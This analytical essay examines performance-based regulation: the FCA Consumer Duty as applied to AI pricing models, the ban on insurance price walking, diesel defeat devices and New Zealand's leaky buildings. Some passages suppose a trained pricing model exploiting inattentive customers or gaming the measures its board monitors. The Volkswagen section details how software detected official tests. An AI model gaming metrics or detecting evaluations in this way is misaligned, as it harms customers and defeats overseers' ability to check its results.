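The FCA introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023 for products then on sale, and a year later for products that firms had stopped selling. The Duty added a twelfth Principle, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The words "act to" make this a duty to pursue a result rather than to guarantee one, so an investment can lose money without anyone having broken the rule.

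Three cross-cutting rules apply to everything a firm does for these customers. The firm must act in good faith towards them, which includes dealing honestly and openly. It must avoid causing them foreseeable harm. It must also help them pursue their financial objectives, for instance by not making it needlessly difficult to leave for a cheaper provider.

The Duty then describes four outcomes in more detail. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples for a car insurer.

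| Outcome | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design each product for an identified group of customers and aim sales at that group | Do not sell an add-on to drivers whose cars it excludes |
| Price and value | Make sure that the price is reasonable relative to the benefits | Count the interest on monthly instalments as part of the price |
| Consumer understanding | Give customers information they can understand and use, when they need it | Show clearly at renewal how the price has changed |
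| Consumer support | Help customers to use the product without unreasonable obstacles | Make cancelling a policy as easy as buying one |

A firm must assess whether its product offers fair value to meet the price and value outcome. It considers the product's benefits and limitations and the total price customers can expect to pay, including later charges. It may also consider its own costs and the prices of similar products. Insurers make much the same assessment under separate product rules that work alongside the Duty. *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), the FCA's enforcement newsletter, states that a product which meets none of a customer's needs is unlikely to be fair value at any price.

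The assessment has no formula for "reasonable". In the invented example of renewal pricing, customers who never compare quotes pay £450 for cover that others get for £350. This gap is not automatically a breach, because the Duty does not require one price for everybody. The insurer has to consider whether £450 is fair to the customers who pay it, and could argue that it is a reasonable price for a year's cover. The FCA could reply that these customers get nothing for the extra £100. A separate and much more exact rule bans insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones, which settles some of these cases without an argument about value.

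### How process returns inside the duty

A regulator cannot directly see whether a firm has pursued good outcomes, so the FCA's Consumer Duty also sets requirements for how firms work. Firms must do what a prudent firm would reasonably do if it offered the same product and took proper account of its customers' needs. They must monitor the results that customers get and check whether some groups do worse than others. At least once a year, the board or its equivalent must review a report on these results and agree what to do about any problems. Firms must also keep evidence of their assessments and give it to the FCA on request.

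These requirements are process rules, mostly management-based, and the FCA enforces them as such. One investigation in its newsletter concerns a small financial advice firm that may not have carried out or documented fair value assessments. Such a firm could breach the Duty without overcharging anyone. In another case, a fund manager could not show that it was delivering fair value or actively monitoring customers' results. The FCA persuaded it to stop accepting new investors and to stop taking fees from its existing funds, and the manager later went into liquidation.

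This arrangement fits Coglianese and Lazer's advice for results that are hard to measure. For a trained model, the records can also show what objective the staff chose and which results they checked. But the annual report must rely on measures such as complaints, cancellations and rejected claims. If an insurer also trains its model to keep those measures within limits, the board may see good figures in a year when customers did badly.

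### Enforcement so far

By July 2026 the FCA had 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty, up from six in its previous enforcement newsletter. It had opened the first in August 2024. It had also commissioned around 30 "skilled person" reviews that referred to the Duty. In these reviews, an outside expert examines a firm and reports to the regulator. The FCA intervened at firms 382 times in the previous financial year, with actions ranging from a conversation to a formal restriction, but that figure is not limited to interventions under the Duty. The latest newsletter lists no completed Duty case that ended in a fine.

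Six of the 11 investigations involve insurance. Three followed a review of how insurers handled home and travel claims, which found delays, high rejection rates and wrong decisions. Another concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by removing features, which lowers its value in a way that a check on prices alone would miss. None of the 11 cases, as the FCA describes them, centres on an AI system, so the Duty is still untested in the kind of case that matters most for learned optimizers.

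Much of the effect so far has come without formal penalties. After the FCA reviewed how insurers valued customers' vehicles, it expected around 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, or about £740 each on average. The FCA also estimates that its use of the fair-value rules saves people who pay for insurance monthly around £157 million a year. These savings relate to the hidden channel in the earlier example, where an overcharge moved from the renewal price to the interest on instalments. Instalment charges are a real source of poor value, and the FCA learned how much they mattered through a special study of that market.

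The FCA did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at £157 million. The Bank of England began to cut interest rates in August 2024, which would probably have made instalments somewhat cheaper anyway, so a simple comparison of charges before and after the FCA intervened would overstate its effect. None of the published figures is a causal estimate of the Duty's effect, and it is unclear whether anyone has produced one. Doing so would be difficult because the Duty took effect on the same day for all products on sale. A researcher might compare these with older, closed products, which the Duty did not cover until a year later, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

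The Duty's scope may soon shrink. In September 2025, after complaints from firms that deal mostly with professional clients, the FCA told the Chancellor that it would consult on changes in 2026. It planned to exclude business with customers outside the UK and to clarify how firms share responsibility when one makes a product and another sells it. These changes would not alter the test of fair value for an ordinary British motorist.

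### Applying the Duty to AI

The FCA has consistently said that it does not need special rules for AI. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, confirmed in December 2025 that the FCA would apply the Duty to AI agents. It would also apply the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. FCA officials had earlier told the Treasury Committee the same thing, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

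In January 2026 the Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for waiting to see what AI would do, and warned that this exposed consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, not a new rulebook. The guidance would cover how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need before relying on AI. The Committee also wanted the Treasury to bring major AI providers under the regime for critical suppliers, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026).

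The FCA launched the Mills Review later that month and published it in July as *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and evidence from firms and consumer groups. It supported the existing framework but found it under strain. Mills arranges uses of AI by what is left for people to do. At one end, a person operates the system as a tool. Further along, people approve what it proposes, and at the far end they only observe the results while it acts within limits they set beforehand. Most financial firms are still near the first stage, but he expects them to move along the scale by 2030.

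Moving along this scale weakens several parts of the Duty. Personalized prices could suit customers better or simply extract more money from them, which the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow calls "unfair value extraction". Mills warns that AI will make the two harder to tell apart. It is also doubtful that a customer's consent at the start is enough when a system makes thousands of small decisions for them over several years. Firms also told the review that they did not know how to prove good outcomes when each customer's experience was different and kept changing.

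Mills's answer relies heavily on process. He wants firms to monitor models while they run, not only validate them before release, because a model may drift or update. An insurer whose model changed prices every day would fall well short of this if it reassessed fair value only once a year. Mills also wants firms to keep records that let someone reconstruct a decision. He doubts that a person "in the loop" protects anybody unless that person has the information and ability to challenge the system.

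Two of the Mills Review's seven recommendations would change what the FCA can see. One is a team within the FCA's AI Lab to assess new models with the firms and developers who build them. This resembles the pre-release review that Gillis and colleagues propose, except that firms would not need the team's approval. The other is for the FCA to use AI agents in its supervision, moving from occasional reviews after the event towards continuous monitoring. This could raise the chance of detecting an overcharge, if the FCA gets the price data and knows what to look for. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the Duty itself to stay the same, with more explanation of how it applies to autonomous systems.

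On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and its schemes for testing AI with firms. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running. The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on outside AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). This is a risk for a small insurer, which may be legally responsible for a model that it bought and cannot inspect.

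The FCA followed with a statement on 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It expects firms to communicate transparently with customers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). The wide audience reflects a gap that Mills had identified. A general-purpose chatbot may steer someone towards a particular policy without doing anything that requires FCA authorization, and the Duty then does not bind its maker. Mills recommended that the FCA begin reviewing this boundary within three to six months.

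### Objections and the FCA's replies

Firms most often complain about uncertainty. The industry body TheCityUK reported that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on how the Duty applies to particular uses of AI, especially if an unregulated company supplies the technology. PwC likewise describes firms dealing with "real uncertainty" about fairness and explanation. It also quotes Rusu's reply that the FCA does not need new rules because the existing frameworks have enough "regulatory bite". But firms are worried about predicting how the FCA will use its powers, not about whether it has enough of them. The testing schemes and the October examples address that worry better, though they help most with uses of AI that firms have already tried.

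A second objection is that a broad duty lets the regulator judge with hindsight. Black describes the fear that regulators will "put the boot in retrospectively" when they dislike a result. Banks believed the FSA did this over PPI by applying new standards to old sales. The FCA responds to this objection in the Duty's wording and its 2022 guidance. A firm must avoid foreseeable harm, and the FCA judges it by what it knew or should have known at the time. The older Principles have a similar safeguard. Black notes that under them the regulator must show that the firm was at fault.

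Foreseeability is harder to apply to a learned optimizer. An insurer may truthfully say that nobody expected its model to single out customers who never compare prices. The FCA could answer that anyone who trains a model on profit should expect it to find some group it can overcharge, and should test for that. If the insurer were liable only for strategies it could have named in advance, it would face less legal risk the less its staff understood the model. The FCA's answer would give it a reason to investigate, and seems the better reading of what a prudent firm would do, but no court has decided the point for a trained pricing model.

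Lawyers also warn that guidance comes to be treated as rules. Before the October examples appeared, Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that they would become an important reference point for boards and compliance teams despite not being binding. After the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies, lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expected tougher supervision and enforcement. The regulator has traditionally replied that guidance protects firms. When the FSA endorsed guidance by trade bodies, it promised that the guidance would be a "shield" and not a "sword", meaning that following it would help a firm's defence and departing from it would not count as a breach. The FCA's guidance is not binding either, and a firm may meet the Duty in other ways.

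A cautious firm will still follow the published examples, because that is the easiest course to defend. With a pricing model, this has the advantage that an engineer can build a specific check into training or testing. If the model overcharges customers in a way that the published checks miss, the PPI judgment means the insurer would still be answerable under the broader duty, but only if someone notices the overcharge.

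## What happened when insurers' pricing models were given a fixed limit?

The FCA has also tried an exact limit on insurers' prices. In January 2022, 18 months before the Consumer Duty took effect, it banned home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer. The ban targeted a pricing strategy that relied on statistical models, and the FCA later measured the ban's effects.

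### How price walking worked

Price walking means raising a customer's price every year they stay. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of a market study, explains how insurers did it. They built each price from expected claims, expenses and a margin, and nearly all set the margin customer by customer. A retention model estimated how likely each customer was to renew at different prices, and a conversion model estimated how likely people asking for a first quote were to buy at different prices. Many firms fed both into a model of the customer's lifetime value, which also counted likely sales of add-ons. Insurers typically offered new customers a low price, sometimes below cost. They recovered the loss by raising the price at renewal, and many kept raising it after that.

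The models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some concerned risk, such as whether a house had a smoke detector. Others, such as the customer's web browser or where they shopped, probably had more to do with what prices the customer would tolerate. Insurers also constantly made small price changes to see how customers reacted.

For a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 on average and those who had stayed more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025). Across home and motor insurance, 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average price for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each.

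### The renewal-price rule

A one-sentence rule in the FCA Handbook chapter *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* bars an insurer from setting a renewal price above the "equivalent new business price", which is what it would charge the same customer for the same policy if the customer were new and came through the same sales channel. The insurer may charge less, and it may still price according to risk.

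The limit applies to the final price, so an insurer can keep its retention model and all 400 factors if that price complies. It would have been easier for insurers to get around a ban on using tenure (the number of years a customer has stayed) as an input, because a model can estimate tenure from other facts, such as age. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), which set out the final rules, reports that motor customers aged 65 and over had an average tenure of more than four years, against less than two for those under 45.

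The FCA had to add many detailed rules to support the single sentence. For instance, it decided that an insurer must count shopping vouchers for new customers, but not free toys, when it works out the equivalent price. It set similar limits on add-ons and on the interest rate for monthly payments. It also wrote rules for old policies that insurers no longer sold, and banned moving existing customers to a new company or a superficially different product mainly to charge them more. A senior manager had to confirm each year that the firm complied. The FCA later published 15 pages of questions and answers. Kaplow describes this cost of deciding in advance, and firms paid some of it too. Among the 11 that reported their costs, the small ones spent about £5 million each on setting up for the whole package and the large ones about £6.3 million.

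From October 2021 the FCA also required general insurance products to offer fair value, including at renewals an insurer could reasonably foresee. When firms asked how to assess this, the FCA declined to give specific illustrations because it thought they would be impractical and would remove firms' flexibility. The consumer group Fairer Finance (2021) worried that every insurer could prove fair value "from one angle or another".

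Some respondents to the consultation predicted that insurers would reduce cover or charge more for extras once they could no longer raise the core price at renewal. The FCA accepted that some insurers might try this, and relied on the separate fair-value rules to stop them.

### Prices before and after

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), written for the FCA, compared prices before and after the rule. It used records from January 2019 to March 2024 from 16 home insurers, with about 80 per cent of the home market, and 13 motor insurers, with about 57 per cent of the motor market. Each firm supplied records for roughly a tenth of its customers, giving about 7.8 million home records and 11.7 million motor records in total.

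| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home, existing minus new | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Motor, existing minus new | −£20.76 | −£109.19 |

The gap between new and existing customers' home insurance prices almost halved, but nearly all of the change came from new customers paying more. Existing customers paid only 49p less on average. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, which was high after 2021, so existing customers' prices fell by more in real terms.

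In motor insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices widened, and the FCA counts this as a success. Existing customers are usually cheaper to insure, partly because they have been driving for longer. Before 2022 they paid similar prices to new customers, so they were overpaying for their risk. Suppose an insurer expects £400 of claims from a new customer and £300 from one who has stayed ten years. If it charges both £450, it makes £50 on the first and £150 on the second. If it can make only £50 on each, the long-standing customer pays £350, which is £100 less than the new one.

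A wider gap could also mean that new customers had become riskier. The margin, which Chan and colleagues define as the price minus expected claims, divided by the price, is better evidence. It rose clearly with customers' tenure before the rule and much less afterwards. This comparison is still imperfect, because several insurers changed how they estimated claims during the period and the years before the rule include the pandemic lockdowns.

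### Estimating the savings

To find out whether the rule lowered prices overall, Chan and colleagues had to separate its effect from that of inflation. The rule applied to every insurer, so there was no untreated group. They compared heavily price-walked policies with policies that had hardly been price-walked.

They first sorted policies into about 15,000 groups by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group g with enough data, they estimated a price-walking coefficient π, the average rise in margin with each extra year of tenure. They then fitted this equation to the price of each policy:

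price = α + τ + β × π × After + error.

Here α is a fixed effect for the group, τ is a fixed effect for the month, and After is 1 from January 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient β shows whether prices fell more in groups where price walking had been heavier. For motor insurance, β was −247. The average π fell by about 0.027, and multiplying the two gives a saving of £6.63 a policy.

Across 27.9 million motor policies a year, that saving comes to £185 million annually, or about £1.6 billion over ten years after the FCA discounts future savings at 3.5 per cent. The ten-year estimate ranges from £163 million to £3.0 billion. For home insurance, Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on average prices and did not put a value on it. The FCA had forecast savings of £4.2 billion across both markets, including £2.5 billion in motor.

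The motor estimate is statistically significant only in the main analysis, which leaves out the most extreme prices. When the FCA's economists kept more of those prices, added controls or estimated π more simply, the effect for all motor customers had the same sign but was no longer significant. The standard errors are also probably too small, because they don't account for the uncertainty in estimating π.

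Many insurers told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before the deadline, which would make the method underestimate the effect. The method could also overestimate it, because insurers that had to cut prices on heavily price-walked policies may have raised them on others to protect their profit. Those increases would be counted as savings on the heavily price-walked policies.

The annex also shows that, among new motor customers, prices fell most, relative to the rest, in the groups where price walking had been heaviest. This is hard to reconcile with the FCA's expectation that new customers would lose their cheapest deals. The evidence that insurers stopped most price walking is much stronger than the evidence that motorists as a whole paid less.

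### Thinner policies and new brands

An insurer that loses profit at renewal may try to recover it elsewhere. Chan and colleagues looked for this in several measures of quality and got mixed results. The compulsory excess, the part of a claim the customer must pay, rose in motor insurance but hardly changed in home insurance. Cover limits for home insurance mostly rose, especially for long-standing customers. Average payouts held steady until 2023, but many claims from after that were still unsettled.

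The data show little sign that insurers shifted to instalment interest, the hidden channel in the earlier example. The average cost of finance on a motor policy rose by 13 per cent, from £24.53 to £27.66, while the total price rose by 12 per cent. The average cost of finance on a home policy fell. The charges may still be unfair, because interest that was too high before the rule could have stayed too high after it.

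People disagree most about whether insurers reduced what their policies covered. Chan and colleagues checked seven common features in each market, such as windscreen cover and legal services, and found no significant change in how often insurers included them in the core policy or sold them as add-ons. But they also cite figures from the comparison site Go.Compare showing that the number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, almost tripled after January 2022. Their sample may have missed much of this increase, because a quarter of the firms in it sold no such policies up to 2024 and two others had introduced them before the rule. They could not tell whether quality had risen or fallen.

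Fairer Finance argued that the rule had helped to push prices up and had accelerated hollowing out, and it found it strange that the FCA would not accept a link. It said many car policies no longer covered windscreens, but conceded that high inflation at the time made the rule's effect hard to isolate. Its managing director, James Daley, has also given another explanation, telling a committee of the UK Parliament that insurers cut cover and raise excesses because they need to rank among the top five brands on comparison sites, which have grown in importance over about the last 20 years. *‘Hollowing out’ of PMI and protection plans as comparison sites dominate* (Simons, 2026) reports that he was still blaming comparison sites in June 2026.

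Both explanations may be right. When insurers could recover a low first price at renewal, they had less need to cut cover to reach the top of the list. The rule stopped them from recovering it but left the pressure to look cheap. This is plausible, but neither side has data that test it. Counting features is also a crude measure of hollowing out, because Motor Finance Online reports that there is no standard definition of an essentials policy and that some insurers raise the excess instead of removing features. Customers may not notice either change, since the consumer organization Which? found that they often misunderstand what a policy covers and that comparison tables show the most straightforward features rather than the most important.

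Chan and colleagues describe two more ways insurers might avoid the rule. In tiered pricing, an insurer renames its existing policy "Gold" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" version for new customers. In brand cycling, it sells under several brands, keeping one cheap to attract new customers while raising prices on another that already has many customers.

A hypothetical example shows why the second could be profitable. An insurer has 100 customers due to renew and 100 new people asking for quotes, and each policy costs £300 to provide. At £320, 40 of the new people buy and 95 existing customers renew. At £400, 5 buy and 85 renew.

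| Strategy | Price for new customers | Price at renewal | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | £320 | £400 | £9,300 |
| Rule, one brand, low price | £320 | £320 | £2,700 |
| Rule, one brand, high price | £400 | £400 | £9,000 |
| Rule, second brand for new customers | £320 | £400 | £9,300 |

With one brand, the insurer earns the most this year by charging everyone £400, but it wins hardly any new customers and will shrink. Adding a second brand at £320 lets it recover the full £9,300, although neither brand charges renewing customers more than its own new customers. Chan and colleagues do not report how common this is. They say the FCA has to judge case by case whether a brand strategy is legitimate.

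### What the limit controlled

The insurers had a strong motive to continue price walking, and their models were well suited to it, yet most stopped. The FCA's supervisors found that breaches usually came from technical errors, such as a system not updating the price when a customer's details changed. In a few cases firms had misunderstood the rules, and the supervisors saw no evidence of deliberate avoidance.

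An exact limit suits a pricing model because an insurer can build it into the calculation. Before sending a renewal notice, the insurer can run the model again as if the customer were new and charge the lower of the two prices. The FCA's economists could not run this check because sales records do not show what a renewing customer would have paid as a new one, so they had to work with groups of policies. A regulator with access to the model could run the check directly.

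The rule limits the difference between two prices, though, not how high they are. The FCA accepts that an insurer may take a larger margin from customers who choose a policy for reasons other than price. These customers also tend to stay, so some of the remaining rise in margins with tenure is lawful. In the earlier example, the inattentive customer's £450 price complies with the renewal-price rule if the model would quote £450 to a new customer with the same characteristics. The rule leaves competition to keep both prices down, but competition does little for a customer who never compares quotes.

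The case is weaker evidence about systems that choose their own strategies. In these firms, models predicted how customers would respond, but people decided what to do with the predictions. The FCA could tell those people to stop and hold a named manager responsible, and many firms changed their practices before they had to. Staff also appear to have made most of the decisions about brands, excesses and cover. A system that controlled all of these might arrive at something like brand cycling without anyone proposing it. Chan and colleagues did not compare simple models with complex ones, so their results cannot show whether more capable models found more ways around the limit.

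The wording of the anti-avoidance rules would then matter a great deal. One rule bans arrangements "designed to" let an insurer treat existing customers as new, which is hard to apply if nobody designed the arrangement. The test in a companion provision is whether the main effect on existing customers is to raise their prices. A regulator could apply that test to a model's strategy without showing what anyone intended.

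## How have firms gamed tests of their performance?

The renewal-price rule worked partly because an insurer can calculate both prices from its own model. An emissions limit is just as exact, but nobody can calculate what an engine will emit on every journey, so the regulator relies on a test. Twice in about 20 years, manufacturers sold diesel engines that passed the US test but polluted far above the limit on the road. Coglianese and Nash (2017) examine this history in *The Law of the Test*, a study of how performance standards work in practice. They argue that such standards are attractive because firms can choose how to meet them, but that this freedom also lets firms find new ways around the test.

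### Truck engines in the 1990s

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits truck engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that help form ozone. In the 1990s, an engine had to pass a laboratory test before it could be sold. The engine was run outside a truck, through a fixed cycle of changing speeds and loads that imitated city traffic. The cycle did not include long-distance highway driving.

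Delaying fuel injection lowers an engine's NOx emissions but increases its fuel consumption. By the 1990s electronic controllers could change the timing from moment to moment, and manufacturers programmed them to inject late under test conditions and early on the highway. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004) report in *Regulating by Litigation* that when the machinery maker John Deere tested two such engines, both switched to earlier injection after a period of steady running, and their fuel economy improved by 16 per cent. The EPA put the usual gain at 4 to 8 per cent.

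The EPA sued seven manufacturers, which settled in October 1998. According to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*, they had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level of NOx. The manufacturers paid $83.4 million in penalties, then a record for an environmental case, and the whole settlement cost them more than $1 billion. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the engines emitted more than a million tons of excess NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

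The penalties came to about $64 an engine. A hypothetical truck that burns $15,000 of diesel a year would save its owner roughly $600 to $1,100 annually, based on the EPA's estimate of the gain in fuel economy. A manufacturer that gave up the strategy while its competitors kept it would have had trouble selling engines.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law, arguing that the numerical limit applied only under test conditions and that their engines did not contain the "defeat devices" that a separate rule prohibited. Morriss and colleagues, whose research Caterpillar partly funded, add that the EPA had known about the practice for years. In June 1991, Mercedes-Benz had shown the agency data on a competitor's engine that changed its timing after running longer than the test cycle. A month later, a programmer told the EPA that Detroit Diesel had hired him to write a defeat device. EPA officials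 said they had discovered the problem only in 1997, but congressional committee staff also concluded that the agency knew in 1991.

Part of the manufacturers' defence is hard to dismiss. Engines tuned for the American test did badly on the European one, and vice versa, but this could happen without any bad motive because engineers who tune an engine to a test tend to neglect whatever the test leaves out. It is much harder to explain innocently why a controller would change its behaviour just after the test would have ended.

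### Volkswagen's cars

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016, *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*). The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and nobody needs to steer, so a steering wheel that stays still at speed strongly suggests a test. If the inputs matched the test, the software adjusted the emissions controls to meet the limit. Otherwise it favoured other kinds of performance. Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines used a timer set to the length of the test, much like the truck engine in the Mercedes data.

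Coglianese and Nash report that Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted more than 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) gives a figure of up to 35 times. The limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, according to the EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, so even the lower figure implies emissions of up to about 2.5 grams per mile. That is roughly twice what the previous American standard allowed, although the EPA cautions that the two standards are not directly comparable.

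The deception lasted nearly seven years. It came to light because a non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. About 500,000 American cars with 2.0-litre engines had the software, and Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

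The American settlement cost Volkswagen $14.7 billion, or about $29,000 for each of those 500,000 cars. The truck manufacturers' whole settlement had cost them roughly $770 an engine. By July 2026, Volkswagen had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

Other manufacturers besides Volkswagen have sold diesel vehicles with suspicious emissions. ICCT estimates that 16 million such vehicles, from all manufacturers, are still on the road in Europe and the UK. It cites a projection that excess pollution from suspect vehicles will cause 205,000 early deaths there between 2009 and 2050. Researchers identified the vehicles from their emissions, not by inspecting their software, so the figures are a better measure of harm than of cheating.

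### The ban on defeat devices

A car that passes the American emissions test can still be illegal, because the law sets a numerical limit and also bans defeat devices. The EPA summarizes the Clean Air Act as prohibiting any device that "intentionally circumvents" the standards. The Act itself is somewhat broader, since it also covers sellers who should have known what a part would do.

The EPA's regulation defines an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of a vehicle's design that senses something, such as temperature or engine speed, to change how the emissions controls work. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The regulation makes exceptions for starting the engine, for protecting it from damage and for conditions that the official test substantially includes.

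A ban on defeat devices needs some exceptions because every engine adjusts itself to conditions. EPA staff observed in 1972 that even a carburettor could technically count as a defeat device. They decided to treat a device as illegal if its maker intended it to "beat the test".

The European Union adopted nearly the same definition but weaker ways of enforcing it. American manufacturers must list their auxiliary devices for the EPA, stating what each one senses and why it is justified. Muncrief and colleagues found no similar procedure in the EU rules of the time. Volkswagen's representatives appeared to rely on this gap when they told British MPs that EU law did not require the company to declare software. They also suggested that exhaust gas recirculation, the main way these cars controlled NOx, was not part of the emissions control system.

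A ban based on purpose is easiest to enforce against software with an obvious switch. Other manufacturers have had more success in court. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the High Court in London mostly rejected claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used defeat devices. The judge examined 20 sample vehicles and found only limited breaches. The wider litigation involves about 1.6 million claimants. Mercedes has also argued in a London court that even customers whose cars had defeat devices lost nothing, as Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports.

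Whatever the court decides, most of the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust, and they can hardly trace an illness to one model of car. In Shavell's analysis, such victims rarely sue, and regulation protects them better than liability does.

### Testing on the road

The 1998 settlements also added a European truck test at 13 steady combinations of speed and load, which better represented highway driving. They capped emissions at about 1.25 times the standard across a broad range of conditions and required tests of engines already in use. Morriss and colleagues accept that an engine built to meet these requirements could not have used the old strategy. They object that the EPA imposed these requirements through lawsuits and avoided public comment.

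After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators began to require "real driving emissions" tests under the Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d standards. In these tests, a car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions on ordinary roads.

Roadside measurements are a fairly independent check on the results. A sensor beside or above the road shines light through the exhaust of each passing car and estimates the NOx from how much light the gases absorb. The measurement takes a moment and needs no equipment on the car, so software would have little chance to react to it. *Detected or not?* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) analyses 359,502 such measurements from Switzerland, Milan, Krakow and Prague, taken between 2021 and 2023.

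NOx readings for the newest diesels were so low that Yang and colleagues checked whether the sensors could detect the gas at all. They measured the instruments' background noise on electric cars, which have no exhaust. NOx from Euro 6d diesels in good working order was at the limit of what the main type of sensor could detect.

Europe had also tightened its NOx limit for diesel cars by about 55 per cent with the earliest Euro 6 standards, so better testing may not explain all of the improvement. But researchers at TU Dresden (2025) report that average NOx from new diesels had risen for years while the limits tightened. They credit the switch to on-road tests with finally bringing emissions into line with the limits. This seems right, since stricter limits alone had failed to reduce emissions before.

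The problem persists. ICCT finds that some diesels certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that American truck tests long left out slow driving and idling, when the exhaust can become too cool for the catalyst to work properly. Cummins, one of the seven manufacturers in the 1998 case, agreed to another settlement, this one for $1.675 billion, over defeat devices on engines in more than 600,000 pickup trucks. The EPA found the devices through tests it had introduced after the Volkswagen scandal, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in ‘Defeat Device’ Settlement* (2024).

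### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code failed in almost the opposite way to the diesel rules, which set an exact limit but relied on a test that firms could beat. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed prescriptions with required results. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency. But the Act's objectives were broad, and New Zealand had hardly any way to check whether they were met.

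May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004) reports that builders then adopted cheaper methods, including new kinds of cladding that resembled stucco. The code had too little detail about keeping moisture out, and neither local councils nor private certifiers could judge whether an unfamiliar cladding would do so. The Act did not require inspections during construction. Developers could also look for a lenient council or hire a private certifier, which drove standards down. Leaks began to appear in the mid-1990s but did not become a national scandal until 2002.

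Estimates of the damage vary widely. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes, while Coglianese later cites nearly 90,000 buildings. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability.

By the time owners could sue, several major building firms had gone into receivership because of the expected repair costs. Many certifiers could no longer get the insurance they needed to work. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and delay makes it worse because a builder that looks solvent when it finishes a house may be out of business by the time the walls rot.

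May does not blame performance standards as such. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until officials could update the code. He thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have dealt with them before they became a crisis. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the government replaced the system in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based.

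### Narrow tests, recognizable tests and late harm

The tests in these cases failed in three different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Some tests cover too few of the conditions that matter. In others, the product can detect that it is being tested. And some harm appears only after the regulator has approved the product, perhaps after the firm has closed.

A little notation separates the two kinds of faulty test. Write an engine's emissions as

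n(c, s),

where c stands for driving conditions, such as speed and load, and s for any other signals available to the software, such as the position of the steering wheel. A narrow test tries too few values of c. The regulator can fix it by adding more, as the EPA did for trucks. With a recognizable test, n depends on s even when c stays the same. Adding more speeds and loads in the laboratory does not help, because the steering wheel still gives the test away. The regulator has to repeat the same driving on a road and compare the results.

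A narrow test can do harm even when firms don't try to game it. Early American air bags passed a test that required them to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, but they killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese attributes this to "tunnel vision", meaning that regulators set a standard for one goal and overlooked others.

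No change to s or c solves late harm, because the harm has not yet happened when the regulator runs the test. The regulator can instead inspect methods while the work is under way, or require insurance that will outlast the firm.

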